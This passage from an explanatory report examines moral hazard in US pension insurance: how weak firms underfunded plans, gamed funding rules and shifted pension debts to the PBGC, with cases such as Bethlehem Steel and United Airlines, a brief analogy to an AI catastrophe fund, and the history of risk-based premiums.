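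Congress never gave the single-employer fund a similar rescue, even when that fund was $29 billion short. Congress raised premiums instead, which was possible because the fund had years of cash left and thousands of solvent companies to charge. The multiemployer fund didn't have enough time or income for that to work. After its first catastrophe, an AI fund might be in a position like the multiemployer fund's, with only a few members to charge and victims who needed the money immediately.

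The rescue could also encourage charity hazard, because the money went to plans in the worst condition and the well-funded ones got nothing. Congress tried to limit this by requiring plans to submit their first applications by the end of 2025. But the trustees of a plan that gets into trouble in 2040 will know about the 2021 rescue and could expect another.

PBGC now expects the multiemployer fund to last about 40 more years. Taxpayer money removed most of the fund's expected debts, but Congress didn't change how PBGC charges plans for risk. The premium will rise to $52 per person in 2031, and a plan that is nearly out of money will still pay the same rate as one that is fully funded.

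## Did the pension guarantee make firms underfund their plans and take more risk?

Falling share prices and interest rates caused much of the damage to PBGC's finances after 2000, but only because companies had put too little money into their pension plans and invested most of it in shares. Brown (2007), in *Guaranteed Trouble*, puts much of the blame for both choices on the design of the insurance. Other studies support Brown on funding, finding that companies close to bankruptcy paid less into their plans, but they disagree about whether those companies also made riskier investments.

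### The right to hand over a plan

A put option is a right to sell something at a fixed price. A farmer with the right to sell wheat at $5 a bushel can use it if the market price falls to $3 and ignore it if the price rises to $8. Coronado and Liang's *The Influence of PBGC Insurance on Pension Fund Finances* recounts how William Sharpe and Jack Treynor showed in the 1970s that pension insurance gives companies a similar right. A company that fails can pass its plan to PBGC, in effect selling PBGC the plan's assets for the value of the pensions the company promised.

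Suppose a firm has no assets outside its pension plan, which owes 100 and holds 100. If the plan buys safe bonds, it can pay every pension with nothing left over. If it instead buys an asset equally likely to end up worth 130 or 70, the firm keeps the extra 30 when the bet succeeds, and the guaranty fund pays the missing 30 when it fails. The bet leaves the plan with 100 on average, the same as the bonds, but the firm gains 15 on average and the fund loses 15. Real companies would gain somewhat less, because they owe tax on any surplus they take out of a plan.

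A firm can also profit from the guarantee by paying less into its plan. If the firm in the example spent 20 on dividends instead of pension contributions and then failed, the fund would have to cover the missing 20. Promising bigger pensions without funding them has the same effect, within PBGC's limits on new benefits.

The option is worth little to most companies. If the firm had another 50 in the bank, it would have to make up the loss of 30 itself, and its average gain from the bet would be zero. Coronado and Liang list other reasons to keep a plan well funded. Contributions are tax-deductible, the plan's investments grow untaxed, and a profitable company has a lot to lose from bankruptcy. So the theory predicts underfunding and extra risk-taking mainly from companies that are likely to fail soon.

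Those companies would have some reason to behave badly even without a guarantee. If PBGC didn't exist, the firm with no other assets would still gain 15 on average from its bet, because its workers would bear the loss, as Studebaker's did. But the insurance likely makes workers resist less, because they have less reason to demand safer investments or look for another job when their pensions are guaranteed.

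The best test of moral hazard would compare plans that have insurance with plans that don't. This comparison is difficult in the United States because Congress insured almost all private plans at once in 1974 and introduced minimum funding rules in the same law. Many company plans were already investing aggressively in the 1950s and 1960s, before PBGC existed.

### Did weak companies pay in less?

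Coronado and Liang studied 468 large American companies in 2003 to see whether riskier ones paid less into their pension plans. They measured risk by each company's chance of defaulting within a year, which the credit-risk firm Moody's KMV estimated from share prices and company accounts.

The median company contributed 23% of its plan's shortfall that year. Coronado and Liang's estimates imply that a company with a 17% chance of default would have contributed almost nothing, and that its plan would have been about 10 percentage points less well funded than that of a company with a 3% chance. Differences in default risk had little effect among the 72% of companies with a negligible chance of default.

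Companies near bankruptcy are short of cash, which could explain their low contributions without any effect from the guarantee. Coronado and Liang tried to account for this by controlling for each company's spare cash flow, and the link between risk and low contributions remained. *In Good Times and in Bad* (Bartram, 2017) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 4,134 American companies between 1992 and 2014. Companies with less cash, lower profits and more debt contributed less. Those with less cash also made more optimistic assumptions about their plans' investment returns.

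Bartram concludes that companies treat their pension plans as part of their own finances. A company that skips a $50 million contribution in effect borrows that amount from its workers and PBGC, without having to persuade a bank that it can repay the money. This makes skipping contributions tempting for a company that banks have started to turn away.

Neither study compares insured plans with uninsured ones, so neither shows how much the guarantee contributed. Canada allows a better comparison, because Ontario was the only province that insured pensions. *Pension Benefit Insurance and Pension Plan Portfolio Choice* (Crossley and Jametti, 2008) describes an earlier study by Nielson and Chan, which found that Ontario's plans held less money per member than plans elsewhere in Canada. But Nielson and Chan had no data on what the plans owed, so Ontario's plans may have held less because they promised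 smaller pensions.

There is less evidence that companies promised too much. Crossley and Jametti cite Niehaus (1990) for the prediction that plans more likely to fail would raise the benefits they pay to retired workers. Coronado and Liang tested something close to this by checking whether pension debts grew faster than pension assets at riskier companies in 2003, and found no clear relationship. But their test covered only one year, which was a bad one for company finances and came long after most of the big pension promises in steel and airlines.

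The funding effect Coronado and Liang measured is also too small to explain the worst failures. The average plan in their sample was about 80% funded, so a 10-point gap would put a risky company's plan at about 70%. The plans that Bethlehem Steel and US Airways handed to PBGC were 45% and 33% funded. These figures aren't fully comparable, because a plan's debts are larger when PBGC takes it over than in its sponsor's accounts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that other things also went wrong.

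### Did they gamble with the money?

The theory does worse at explaining how firms invested. Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded plans held more of their pension money in government debt and cash, while strong companies with well-funded plans held more in shares. Individual plans also tended to move into safer assets as their sponsors got weaker. This is the opposite of what the example of the bet would lead us to expect.

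Coronado and Liang found no link in either direction between a company's financial condition and how much of its pension money it kept in shares. About two thirds of the companies they studied kept between 60% and 75% in shares. Intel, which had an excellent credit rating, kept all of its pension money in shares. Pension managers may choose similar portfolios because they don't want to be seen doing much worse than everybody else.

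Crossley and Jametti did find an effect. They compared 1,378 Canadian plans between 1998 and 2004 and estimated that insured plans held 2.2 percentage points more of their money in shares than similar uninsured ones, an increase of about 5% relative to the average plan. They looked at investments because Ontario already charged plans more for being underfunded but charged nothing extra for risky investments.

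This is the most direct evidence that a guarantee changes how companies invest, but the effect is small. The average plan held C$410 million, so 2.2 points is about C$9 million more in shares. If share prices fell by 30%, the plan would lose an extra C$2.7 million, or less than 1% of its assets. Ontario guaranteed only C$1,000 a month per person, and a more generous guarantee might have had a larger effect. Ontario's plans might also have differed in some other way that explains the result, though the two differences in pension rules that Crossley and Jametti identified should have made them more cautious.

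Rauh's result is easier to reconcile with the theory if a company that goes bankrupt loses more than its pension plan. Suppose a firm has 20 in cash and a business worth 40 that it can't sell or borrow against and would lose in bankruptcy. Its pension plan owes 100 and can hold either safe bonds or an investment that will gain or lose 30.

If the plan holds 100, the firm should choose the bonds, which leave it with its cash and business, worth 60. The bet would leave it with 90 half the time and nothing the other half, when it would face a pension bill of 30 that it couldn't pay. That averages 45, so the bet is worse for the firm than the bonds, even though PBGC would bear part of the loss.

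If the plan holds only 60, the bonds leave a shortfall of 40. The firm can't pay that, so it goes bankrupt and ends up with nothing. The bet gives it a 50% chance of a shortfall of only 10, which it could pay out of its cash and stay in business. The bet raises the firm's average result from zero to 25, so the firm has an incentive to gamble.

We would therefore expect weak companies to invest carefully while that can still save them, and to take risks once it can't. Guan and Lui (2016), in *The Effect of Regulations on Pension Risk Shifting*, found that financially distressed companies in the United States with severely underfunded plans shifted into riskier investments. They found less of this in Britain after its pension insurer adjusted premiums for risk, and in the Netherlands, where plans must be fully funded. Bartram found no general tendency for risky companies to invest their pension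 money more riskily, but some evidence that they did so in the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008.

The pattern Rauh found has also changed. Ioannidou, Pinto and Wang (2026), in *Corporate Pension Risk-Taking in a Low Interest Rate Environment*, made the same kind of comparison using data from 1990 to 2007 and from 2009 to 2015. Better-funded plans held more shares in the first period, as Rauh had found, but worse-funded plans held more in the second. By then very low interest rates had left many plans severely underfunded, so more companies may have had little to lose, as in the example. But low rates also made bonds less attractive to everyone, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that companies were gambling at PBGC's expense.

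To study the 2021 rescue of multiemployer plans, Michael Dambra, Phillip Quinn and John Wertz compared more than 1,000 of these plans with single-employer union plans that had never received a bailout. Their study covered 2018 to 2021, according to the Foster School of Business' *New Research*. After the rescue, the multiemployer plans moved into riskier investments, promised larger benefits and spent more on administration.

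These changes were concentrated among the better-funded plans, which got no money from the rescue. This fits the concern that the rescue would encourage charity hazard. The data cover only the first full year after the rescue, so it isn't clear whether they lasted.

### How a plan with 45% of its money reported 84%

Companies could underfund their plans so badly partly because the official figures hid the shortfall. In Brown's account, Bethlehem Steel's plan was 78% funded on the official measure in 1996, so the company had to make extra contributions, pay PBGC the additional charge for underfunding and warn its workers. The company contributed $354 million that year, share prices rose, and by 1997 the official figure had reached 91%. The law treated that as fully funded, so all three duties ended.

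Bethlehem's finances then got worse. In 2001, the year it went bankrupt, its debt had the lowest possible rating, but its pension plan was still officially 84% funded. When PBGC took over the plan in 2002, the plan held 45% of what it owed and was $4.3 billion short. PBGC took on $3.7 billion of that, and workers and pensioners lost the other $600 million. Bethlehem's premiums over the five years before its bankruptcy came to less than 2% of the shortfall.

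The US Airways pilots' plan was 94% funded on the official measure, but it was 33% funded when it ended, with a shortfall of $2.5 billion. In the previous six years, the airline had not been required to make any of the extra contributions for underfunded plans.

Several rules together produced these figures. A plan could report a smoothed value for its assets, up to 20% above their market value. It could also value its debts using a four-year average interest rate, which made the debts look smaller whenever rates were falling.

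Suppose a plan has $500 million in assets and owes pensions, due in 20 years, that are worth $1 billion today at a 5% interest rate. It is 50% funded. If it reports its assets as $600 million and uses an averaged rate of 6%, its reported debts fall to $827 million and it appears 73% funded. Companies had further discretion over how they calculated their debts, and in practice they had to fund only 90% of them.

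A company that contributed more than the minimum in a good year could also save the excess as a credit and use it to skip a later payment. The credit grew each year at the plan's expected return. If a company paid in an extra $100 million and the plan expected to earn 8% a year, the credit would be worth $126 million after three years. If the plan had put the money into shares that lost 30%, only $70 million would be left, but the company could still use the full $126 million in place of cash. Bethlehem used such credits to avoid paying anything more in 2000 and 2001.

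Sponsors of badly underfunded plans could often raise benefits and could take 30 years to pay for the increase, but PBGC began guaranteeing it much sooner.

Accounting rules explain only part of the difference between 84% and 45%. Share prices also fell between the two dates, and the official figure was for a plan whose sponsor would stay in business. When a plan closes, PBGC instead values its debts at about what an insurance company would charge to take them on, which is usually more. Brown doesn't separate these causes. But an insurer needs to know what a plan would cost if its sponsor failed, and the official figure was a poor guide to that.

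Outsiders could not easily correct for the errors. PBGC's director testified in 2005 that a plan's full annual report was typically two and a half years old when it reached the agency. Companies with the riskiest plans had to send PBGC better and more recent information, but the law kept that information secret from workers and investors.

How plans value their assets also seems to affect how they invest. *Regulation and Pension Fund Risk-Taking*, a study of almost 600 pension funds in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands from 1992 to 2011, found that funds that had to use market values held about 7% less in risky assets. One would expect this, because rules that smooth out losses make shares look safer than they are. But the study reports an association, and cautious regulators may differ from others in more than their valuation rules.

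### What the 2006 reform changed

Congress tightened the rules in the Pension Protection Act of 2006. Companies had to aim for 100% funding instead of 90%, and to make up a shortfall over seven years instead of 30. They could smooth assets and interest rates over no more than two years. The act restricted the use of credits and limited benefit increases in underfunded plans. Plans at risk of failing had to calculate their debts more cautiously, for example by assuming everyone who could retire in the next ten years would do so as early as possible.

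Brown thinks most of these changes were improvements but that they still left serious gaps. Smoothing remained because industry groups argued that market values would make contributions too unpredictable. The credits also remained, in a more limited form. PBGC still could not charge higher premiums to companies that were likely to go bankrupt, and the better information about the riskiest plans stayed secret.

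Congress was most lenient with airlines, whose plans had just cost PBGC billions. Airlines that stopped adding new benefits also got an exemption that let them take 17 years to make up their shortfalls and value their pension debts at an interest rate 2 to 3 percentage points higher than other companies used. Valuing a pension due in 20 years at 8% instead of 5% makes the debt look 43% smaller.

Under the 2006 rules, other companies whose plans fell below 80% funded had to make up the shortfall in two years instead of seven, and could no longer use their credits. Ioannidou and colleagues found that 44% of the plans in their sample were just above 80% in 2011. This was partly good, since companies made larger voluntary contributions to stay above the threshold, but it also suggests that many aimed for the least funding that would avoid a penalty.

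The tighter rules may also have encouraged gambling. An underfunded plan that holds bonds will almost certainly need more money from its sponsor, while one that holds shares might recover without it. Ioannidou and colleagues tested this with a 2012 law that suddenly relaxed the rules by replacing the two-year average interest rate used to value pension debts with a 25-year average. Rates had been much higher in the past, so debts shrank on paper, and the median plan went from 80% funded to 96% in a year without any new money.

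The change had the largest effect on pensions due within five years, so it helped some plans more than others. Ioannidou and colleagues divided plans that had been 80% to 85% funded into those that got more relief and those that got less. For each extra percentage point of relief, a plan cut the proportion of its money in shares by 0.31 points. The two groups' relief differed by 4.7 points on average, which implies a cut of about 1.5 points, or about $10 million for a plan of average size. The cuts were largest at companies with heavy debts and a high chance of default, as the option theory predicts.

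The relief also cut companies' compulsory contributions by 46%. Plans held safer investments, but their real shortfalls were no smaller than before. Congress had added the measure to a transport bill to raise revenue, since companies that pay less into their pensions have smaller tax deductions. Congress has since extended the relief, including in the 2021 act that rescued the multiemployer plans.

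## How did firms leave their pension debts to the fund?

A company that skips pension contributions normally has to make them up later. It gains permanently only if it can pass the plan to PBGC and stay in business, a move critics call dumping.

### Paying 30 percent and walking away

Before 1986, a healthy company could end an underfunded plan whenever it liked. PBGC paid the guaranteed pensions and billed the company for the shortfall, but only up to 30% of the company's net worth, so underfunding beyond that point added nothing to the bill. A company worth $100 million with a $50 million shortfall would pay $30 million and leave $20 million to the fund.

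Companies could also try to shrink the net worth used to limit what they owed. *The Economics of Pension Insurance* (Ippolito 1989), written while Ippolito was PBGC's chief economist, gives the example of a holding company with three subsidiaries worth $100 million each, one of which has a pension plan that is $50 million short. If only that subsidiary is liable, the group pays 30% of $100 million, or $30 million, and avoids paying the other $20 million. If the whole control group is liable, the limit rises to 30% of $300 million, or $90 million, so the group pays the full $50 million.

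ERISA made a firm's whole control group liable for its pension debts, but PBGC had to go to court to establish the scope of that liability. Avon Sole, part of the Ouimet group, ended its plan in 1975. A bankruptcy judge ruled that the rest of the group owed nothing, but higher courts reversed the ruling.

The group could also sell the subsidiary before its plan failed. In 1977 International Harvester owned an unprofitable steel mill, Wisconsin Steel. Closing it would have left Harvester with an estimated $86 million in unfunded pensions. Harvester sold it to Envirodyne, a company with a net worth of $8.5 million and no steelmaking experience, and lent it most of the price. Envirodyne stopped paying in 1980, Harvester seized the collateral, and the mill went bankrupt. The mill's pension plans were $55 million short of the guaranteed benefits. PBGC sued Harvester, arguing that it had sold the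 mill mainly to get rid of the pension debt, and the case was still in court in 1988.

Congress closed most of these routes in 1986, when it began requiring a company to be in serious financial trouble before it could hand over an underfunded plan. A company that sells a subsidiary mainly to escape its pension debt also remains liable if the plan ends within five years. In 1987 Congress made employers liable for the whole shortfall instead of 30% of their net worth.

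### LTV's follow-on plans

Workers usually have a strong reason to oppose ending their plan. Ippolito estimates that they could lose 25% to 75% of what their pensions would have been worth if the plan had continued, partly because they stop earning benefits based on their higher future salaries. A company that ended its plan would also find it harder to hire new workers.

A follow-on plan removes that obstacle. Suppose a company owes a retired steelworker $1,000 a month, of which PBGC guarantees $800. The company ends the plan and sets up a new one that pays the missing $200. The steelworker loses nothing, the company's monthly cost drops from $1,000 to $200, and the union has no reason to object. Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel and its union proposed a version that would have paid pensioners 95% of the benefits PBGC did not guarantee.

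The steelmaker LTV went bankrupt in 1986. Its pension plans had more than 100,000 members and over $2 billion in unfunded guaranteed benefits, and PBGC soon took over four of the plans. In June 1987 LTV agreed with its union to set up follow-on plans. PBGC responded in September by returning three of the four plans to LTV, using its power under ERISA to restore a plan it has ended. It argued that the follow-on plans abused the insurance and that LTV's finances had improved.

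LTV won in the lower courts, but in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. the LTV Corp* (1990) the Supreme Court upheld PBGC's power to restore the plans and its policy against follow-on plans. This was probably PBGC's most valuable court victory, because it kept companies from buying their workers' consent with the fund's money.

LTV went bankrupt again, and in 2002 PBGC took over its plans for good, at a cost of about $1.9 billion (Brannick, *At the Crossroads of Three Codes*). PBGC's earlier victory was still valuable because LTV and its plans had paid the pensions in the meantime.

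### Where the fund stands in a bankruptcy

After 1986, firms shed pension debts mainly through Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates what it owes. Lenders with collateral, such as a bank with a claim on an airline's planes, are paid first. Most of PBGC's claim is unsecured, so the agency shares what is left with suppliers, bondholders and other unsecured creditors.

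Suppose a bankrupt company is worth $5 billion and owes $4 billion to lenders with collateral. It also owes $10 billion to unsecured creditors, including $3 billion to PBGC. The unsecured creditors share the remaining $1 billion, so each gets 10 cents on the dollar and PBGC gets $300 million.

PBGC can sometimes recover more outside bankruptcy, because it can claim a lien on the assets of a company that doesn't pay. But a bankruptcy filing stops it from enforcing a new lien on the bankrupt company. The lien for a failed plan's shortfall is also limited to 30% of the control group's net worth, and a bankrupt group usually has little or none.

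Bankruptcy also let buyers acquire failing companies' assets without their pension debts. Brannick describes how the investor Wilbur Ross bought the assets of LTV and Bethlehem Steel on condition that they first went through bankruptcy and left their pension debts with PBGC. The company Ross formed to run the mills agreed to a $4.5 billion takeover in 2004, which reportedly earned him about $300 million. Some of that profit may have come from a recovery in steel prices, but Ross's condition suggests that the mills were worth much less with the pension debts attached.

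### United Airlines, 2002 to 2006

United Airlines had the largest pension failure in the fund's history. In spring 2002 it agreed to raise its mechanics' pensions by 45%, according to GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2005), and in December it filed for Chapter 11. It had paid no cash into its pilots' plan since 2000 because, like Bethlehem, it used funding credits. Bradley Belt, who ran PBGC at the time, pointed out that this was legal and called that the tragedy of the case (*Testimony of Bradley D. Belt*, 2005).

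United first tried to leave bankruptcy by borrowing, without ending its pension plans. Its chief executive, Tilton (2005), says in *Preventing the Next Pension Collapse* that it spent 14 months preparing a business plan to win a federal loan guarantee. The government rejected its final application, for $1.1 billion, in mid-2004 and told it to seek private finance. United then stopped contributing to its pensions. It said that private lenders wouldn't provide the money it needed to leave bankruptcy unless it ended the plans and cut labour costs further.

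PBGC moved to end the pilots' plan on December 30, 2004, and on April 22, 2005 it settled with United over all four plans. United got rid of the plans, and PBGC got securities in the reorganised airline. PBGC also gave up its right to restore the plans, a power it had won in the LTV case, because United said lenders wouldn't finance the airline while PBGC could still use it. The Los Angeles Times' *United Airlines Cleared to Shed Pension Plans* (2005) reports that bankruptcy judge Eugene Wedoff approved the deal on May 10. United left bankruptcy on February 1, 2006.

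The settlement changed which legal test the courts applied. A company in Chapter 11 can end a plan only if the judge finds that it couldn't pay its debts and stay in business with the plan in place. It also can't end a plan this way if doing so would break a union contract. Neither rule applies when PBGC ends a plan itself to limit its losses. A federal judge upheld the termination of United's pilots' plan in 2006 as "necessary to avoid an unreasonable increase in PBGC's liability", according to AviationPros' *Judge Upholds Termination Of United Airlines Pilots' Pension Plan* (2006).

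The pilots' union had agreed not to oppose the end of its members' plan, according to FindLaw's *In re UAL Corporation (Pilots' Pension Plan Termination)*. The flight attendants' union fought the settlement, but a federal appeals court rejected its challenge. PBGC says it agreed to the settlement only after concluding that United couldn't reorganise while keeping its pensions.

United's plans owed $16.8 billion and held $7 billion, leaving a shortfall of $9.8 billion. PBGC's guarantee covered $6.6 billion of the shortfall, and the plans' members lost the other $3.2 billion. The $6.6 billion figure later rose to $7.3 billion. PBGC valued what it recovered at about $1.6 billion, or 16 cents per dollar of the shortfall, and had to share some of that with the members. It said at the time that this was more than it would have received as an ordinary unsecured creditor, according to LawFuel. United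 expected to save more than $4.4 billion in contributions, according to PLANSPONSOR.

The losses fell mostly on people who were still working, as GAO's estimates show:

| Group | Working members facing cuts | Pensioners facing cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 99% | 50% |
| Ground employees | 100% | 39% |
| Managers, office and customer service staff | 93% | 26% |
| Flight attendants | 74% | Under 1% |

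Almost 7,000 of the 59,000 working members stood to lose at least half of the pension they had earned, compared with fewer than 300 of the 35,000 pensioners. Pensioners did better because they have a higher priority when PBGC divides up a failed plan's assets. Tilton said that most workers other than pilots could reduce their losses substantially by working until 65.

United later became profitable, and people asked PBGC to return the plans to the company. PBGC replied that it couldn't because it had waived its right to do so.

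### Pressure on rival airlines

Airlines that still had pension plans now had to compete with one that had shed $9.8 billion in pension debt, and their premiums would help cover the cost. Belt testified that the heads of the older airlines had publicly called this an unfair advantage and said they might have to end their own plans. After United's failure, airlines accounted for about 38% of all claims on the fund but had paid only 2.6% of its premiums.

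The cost advantage was fairly modest. GAO calculated that traditional pensions cost the older airlines about 0.4 cents for each seat flown one mile, or about $600 on a 150-seat flight of 1,000 miles. That was 15% of their cost gap with the low-cost airlines. GAO also found no clear evidence that bankrupt airlines harmed their competitors. One study it cited found that airlines tended to cut fares somewhat before going bankrupt, but their rivals didn't lose passengers. But that evidence came from earlier bankruptcies, before any airline had shed a pension debt as large as United's.

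Delta and Northwest filed for bankruptcy in September 2005, four months after the court approved United's deal. PBGC estimated that it could owe $11.2 billion if both airlines ended their plans. United's example may have encouraged them, but both were also losing money on expensive fuel, and stricter bankruptcy rules were due to take effect a month later. PBGC eventually took over only Delta's pilots' plan. The funding exemption for airlines in the 2006 reform helped the two airlines keep their other plans.

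American Airlines avoided bankruptcy until 2011, then proposed to end all its pension plans. PBGC publicly objected, and American froze the plans instead. Its workers stopped earning new benefits, but the airline remained responsible for those they had already earned. The case suggests that PBGC could resist a large company if it was willing to fight, and that ending pension plans was less essential to an airline's survival than managers tended to say.

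### How well did the countermeasures work?

The distress tests largely stopped healthy companies from dumping their plans. Few companies would go bankrupt just to escape a pension debt, because bankruptcy usually wipes out the shareholders and legal fees can be high. United, for example, had spent nearly $260 million on them by June 2005. But for a company that is already bankrupt, ending its pension plan costs little extra. Whether it passes the distress test also depends heavily on what lenders will accept, and lenders prefer a borrower without a pension debt.

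In the Kaiser Aluminum case, PBGC argued that a judge should consider separately whether the company could afford each plan. The courts considered all the plans together, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Reorganization Test of ERISA 4041 Applies to Pension Plans* explains. A bankrupt company with one very expensive plan and several cheap ones may therefore be able to terminate them all.

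Control-group liability works well when one subsidiary fails and the rest of the group is healthy, but it recovers little if the whole group is bankrupt, as United's was. It also generally requires common ownership of at least 80%, so a parent that owns 79% of a company can escape it. Even when a company agrees to cover a pension debt, the fund may not collect. When Eastern Airlines went bankrupt in 1989, its sister company Continental agreed to cover much of Eastern's pension shortfall. Brannick recounts that two months after a court approved the deal, Continental filed for bankruptcy and rejected the deal.

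Congress added a termination premium in 2006. A company that ends an underfunded plan in bankruptcy and then recovers must pay PBGC $1,250 per member per year for three years. The charge doesn't apply to bankruptcies that began before October 18, 2005, so United didn't owe it. For United's 120,000 members it would have been $450 million, less than 5% of the shortfall. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that a company can't use its bankruptcy to cancel the charge. But a company that sells its business and liquidates will rarely have money left to pay it, so the premium mostly affects companies that survive.

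PBGC can end a pension plan itself before the company adds to the debt. Some steelmakers' plans, for example, promised extra benefits to workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed, and PBGC could avoid paying for those by ending the plan before the closure. *Controlling Losses of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation*, Feldman and Phaup's 1993 study for the Congressional Budget Office, suggested ending the plans of nearly insolvent companies before their owners took desperate gambles, if PBGC could identify those companies in time. If PBGC acted too early, however, it would take on a debt that the company might have paid.

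PBGC's power to end a plan may be more useful as a threat. If PBGC ends a plan just before a takeover, the seller's whole control group owes the shortfall at once, while it still has money, so sellers would usually prefer to negotiate. When the German carmaker Daimler sold most of Chrysler in 2007, it agreed to guarantee up to $1 billion if Chrysler's plans ended within five years. When Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, Daimler agreed to pay $600 million into the plans, which stayed with the reorganised company. A similar guarantee would have been very useful to PBGC when Harvester sold Wisconsin Steel.

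### Britain's powers over parents and former owners

Britain set up a pension insurer, the Pension Protection Fund, in 2005, along with a separate Pensions Regulator that can pursue a company's owners for its pension debts. In the United States, parent companies that own a large enough share are automatically liable. British parent companies aren't, but the regulator can make them pay if it shows that this would be reasonable.

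It has two main tools. A contribution notice requires a person or company to pay money into a plan because they seriously harmed it or tried to avoid a debt to it. The notice can cover things they did up to six years earlier. A financial support direction requires related companies to support a plan financially when its employer is too weak, even if they did nothing wrong. Both can apply to shareholders with as little as a third of the votes, compared with 80% in the United States.

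In March 2015 the retailer Philip Green sold BHS, a chain of British department stores, for £1 to a company led by Dominic Chappell, who had been bankrupt and had no retail experience. BHS collapsed 13 months later, and its pension plans were about £571 million short of what an insurer would have charged to take them on. The pensions regulator started proceedings against Green, who agreed in February 2017 to pay up to £363 million. It later ordered Chappell to pay about £9.5 million.

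Green's payment covered about 64% of the shortfall, compared with the 16% that PBGC recovered from United. The money gave members better pensions than the Pension Protection Fund would have paid, though many still got less than BHS had promised. But Green was a billionaire facing a public scandal, and other cases have been much slower. The television rental company Box Clever failed in 2003, and in 2019 the regulator was still in court with ITV, one of the company's former parents. Britain has since made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to deliberately avoid a pension debt or recklessly put a plan at risk.

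The British approach covers sales like Harvester's better than American law does, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to avoid the debt. But it costs more to enforce, and owners can't be sure in advance what they might owe. Companies can reduce that uncertainty by asking the regulator to approve a deal beforehand. Neither system helps much if the whole corporate group is out of money.

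### Were these tricks or real losses?

Tilton defended United by arguing that 62,000 jobs depended on ending the pensions, and that the plans would have ended anyway if the airline had collapsed. Judge Wedoff seemed to agree, calling a deal that kept the airline running the "least bad" choice. PBGC would probably also have recovered less from a liquidation. The older airlines had real losses, totalling $28 billion on their operations from 2001 to 2004, after a recession, the September 11 attacks and competition from cheaper airlines.

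The number of jobs saved is less certain. GAO found that when an airline shrinks or closes, others usually replace most of its flights fairly quickly, so some of United's workers would have found jobs elsewhere, perhaps at lower pay.

Feldman and Phaup note that underfunding by struggling companies was lawful, and many would argue reasonable, because the law didn't require a company fighting for survival to put its pension plan first. Davies (2005) reports in *Pensions in Peril* that Christian Weller, an economist at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that the fund's losses were probably exceptional and might not recur for a long time.

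These arguments explain what happened after 2001 better than what happened before. In 2000 the older airlines made $4.1 billion in profit and could have put $4.2 billion into their pension plans tax-free, but they contributed about $136 million. Some companies also promised larger pensions when they were already in trouble. Davies writes that TWA raised pensions by more than $100 million in the early 1990s, while it was bankrupt, in exchange for lower wages. United raised its mechanics' pensions about seven months before it filed for bankruptcy.

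By 2005, ending its pension plans may well have been United's only way to survive. The airlines had more choice in the late 1990s, when the fund could not make them pay in more than the law required.

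## Did charging riskier pension plans more solve the problem?

An insurer that can't refuse customers can still charge riskier ones more. PBGC couldn't do that until 1988, because Congress had set the same premium per person for every plan. Congress has since raised premiums greatly and made underfunded plans pay extra. The higher premiums helped the fund recover, but a company's premium still doesn't depend on how likely the company is to fail. By 2026 the main complaint was that most companies were paying too much.

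### From $1 to $111 a person

The first premium, in 1974, was $1 a year for each person in a plan. According to Ippolito (2004), Congress chose it with little idea of what the insurance would cost. In April 1974, before the law passed, the Nixon administration had recommended a flat charge because it was easy to calculate and collect. The administration conceded that the charge "does very little to reflect insurance risk", but expected a more risk-based system to replace it within a few years (Topoleski 2012, *Proposals to Change Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation's (PBGC) Premium Structure*). Congress later raised the premium to $2.60 and expected that to be enough for at least five years, but the fund stayed in deficit.

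The rates below come from Topoleski and from PBGC's *Premium rates*. The early caps come from a Congressional Budget Office study, *The Risk Exposure of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (Kiska, Lucas and Phaup, 2005).

| Years | Flat premium per person | Charge per $1,000 of underfunding | Cap on that charge, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1977 | $1 | None | |
| 1978–1985 | $2.60 | None | |
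| 1986–1987 | $8.50 | None | |
| 1988–1990 | $16 | $6 | $34 |
| 1991–2005 | $19 | $9 | $53, then none after mid-1996 |
| 2006–2012 | $30 to $35 | $9 | None |
| 2013 | $42 | $9 | $400 |
| 2016 | $64 | $30 | $500 |
| 2019 | $80 | $43 | $541 |
| 2023 | $96 | $52 | $652 |
| 2026 | $111 | $52 | $751 |

Congress created the charge for underfunding in 1987, partly to encourage companies to put more money into their plans. For its first 20 years, the charge had large exemptions. A plan paid nothing for being underfunded, however short of money it was, if its sponsor contributed the most it could deduct from its taxes. Brown cites an estimate that such exemptions let as much as 90% of the true underfunding escape the charge.

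Bethlehem Steel paid $15 million in underfunding premiums in 1996 and $17 million in 1997, then none from 1998 until its plan failed. If the rate of $9 per $1,000 had applied to the $4.3 billion shortfall that PBGC eventually found, the company would have owed about $39 million a year.

The exemption for plans that had contributed the maximum ended in 2008, but Congress brought back a cap in 2013. The cap is now $751 per member, which a plan reaches when it is about $14,400 short per member. Underfunding beyond that doesn't raise its premium. The cap may be lower for plans sponsored by small employers, generally those with fewer than 25 employees. United's plans were about $82,000 short per member when they failed. At 2026 rates, plans like those would owe about $510 million a year without the cap and $90 million with it. The cap protects struggling companies from bills they couldn't pay,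 but it gives the biggest discount to the plans in the worst condition.

### Two companies, one price

Suppose two companies' pension plans are each $100 million short. One company has a 0.1% chance of failing in the next year, and the other has a 10% chance. If PBGC has to cover the whole shortfall when a company fails, its expected loss for the year is $0.1 million from the first company and $10 million from the second.

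Both companies pay the same $5.2 million for underfunding, assuming neither reaches the cap. That is 52 times the expected cost of insuring the safe company and about half the expected cost of insuring the weak one. Under the $9 rate that applied until 2013, each would have paid $0.9 million, and the weak company's premium would have covered less than a tenth of the expected cost of insuring it.

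The flat premium has a similar problem, since an employer pays $111 per person whether the pension is $50,000 or $1,000. Kiska and colleagues found that the 10% of companies with the least insured benefits per person paid almost four times as much for each dollar of insurance as the 10% with the most. Companies with young or low-paid workers lose most because they have smaller pension debts per person. Kiska and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason newer companies rarely offered defined-benefit pensions.

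### What a private insurer would have charged

Brown reports that Boyce and Ippolito estimated the market price of PBGC's insurance at about twice the actual premium, and that three other studies estimated it at four to six times the premium. Kiska and colleagues, who wrote one of those three studies, put it at 6.5 times, which would have raised the 2005 rates to $123.50 a person and $58.50 per $1,000 of underfunding.

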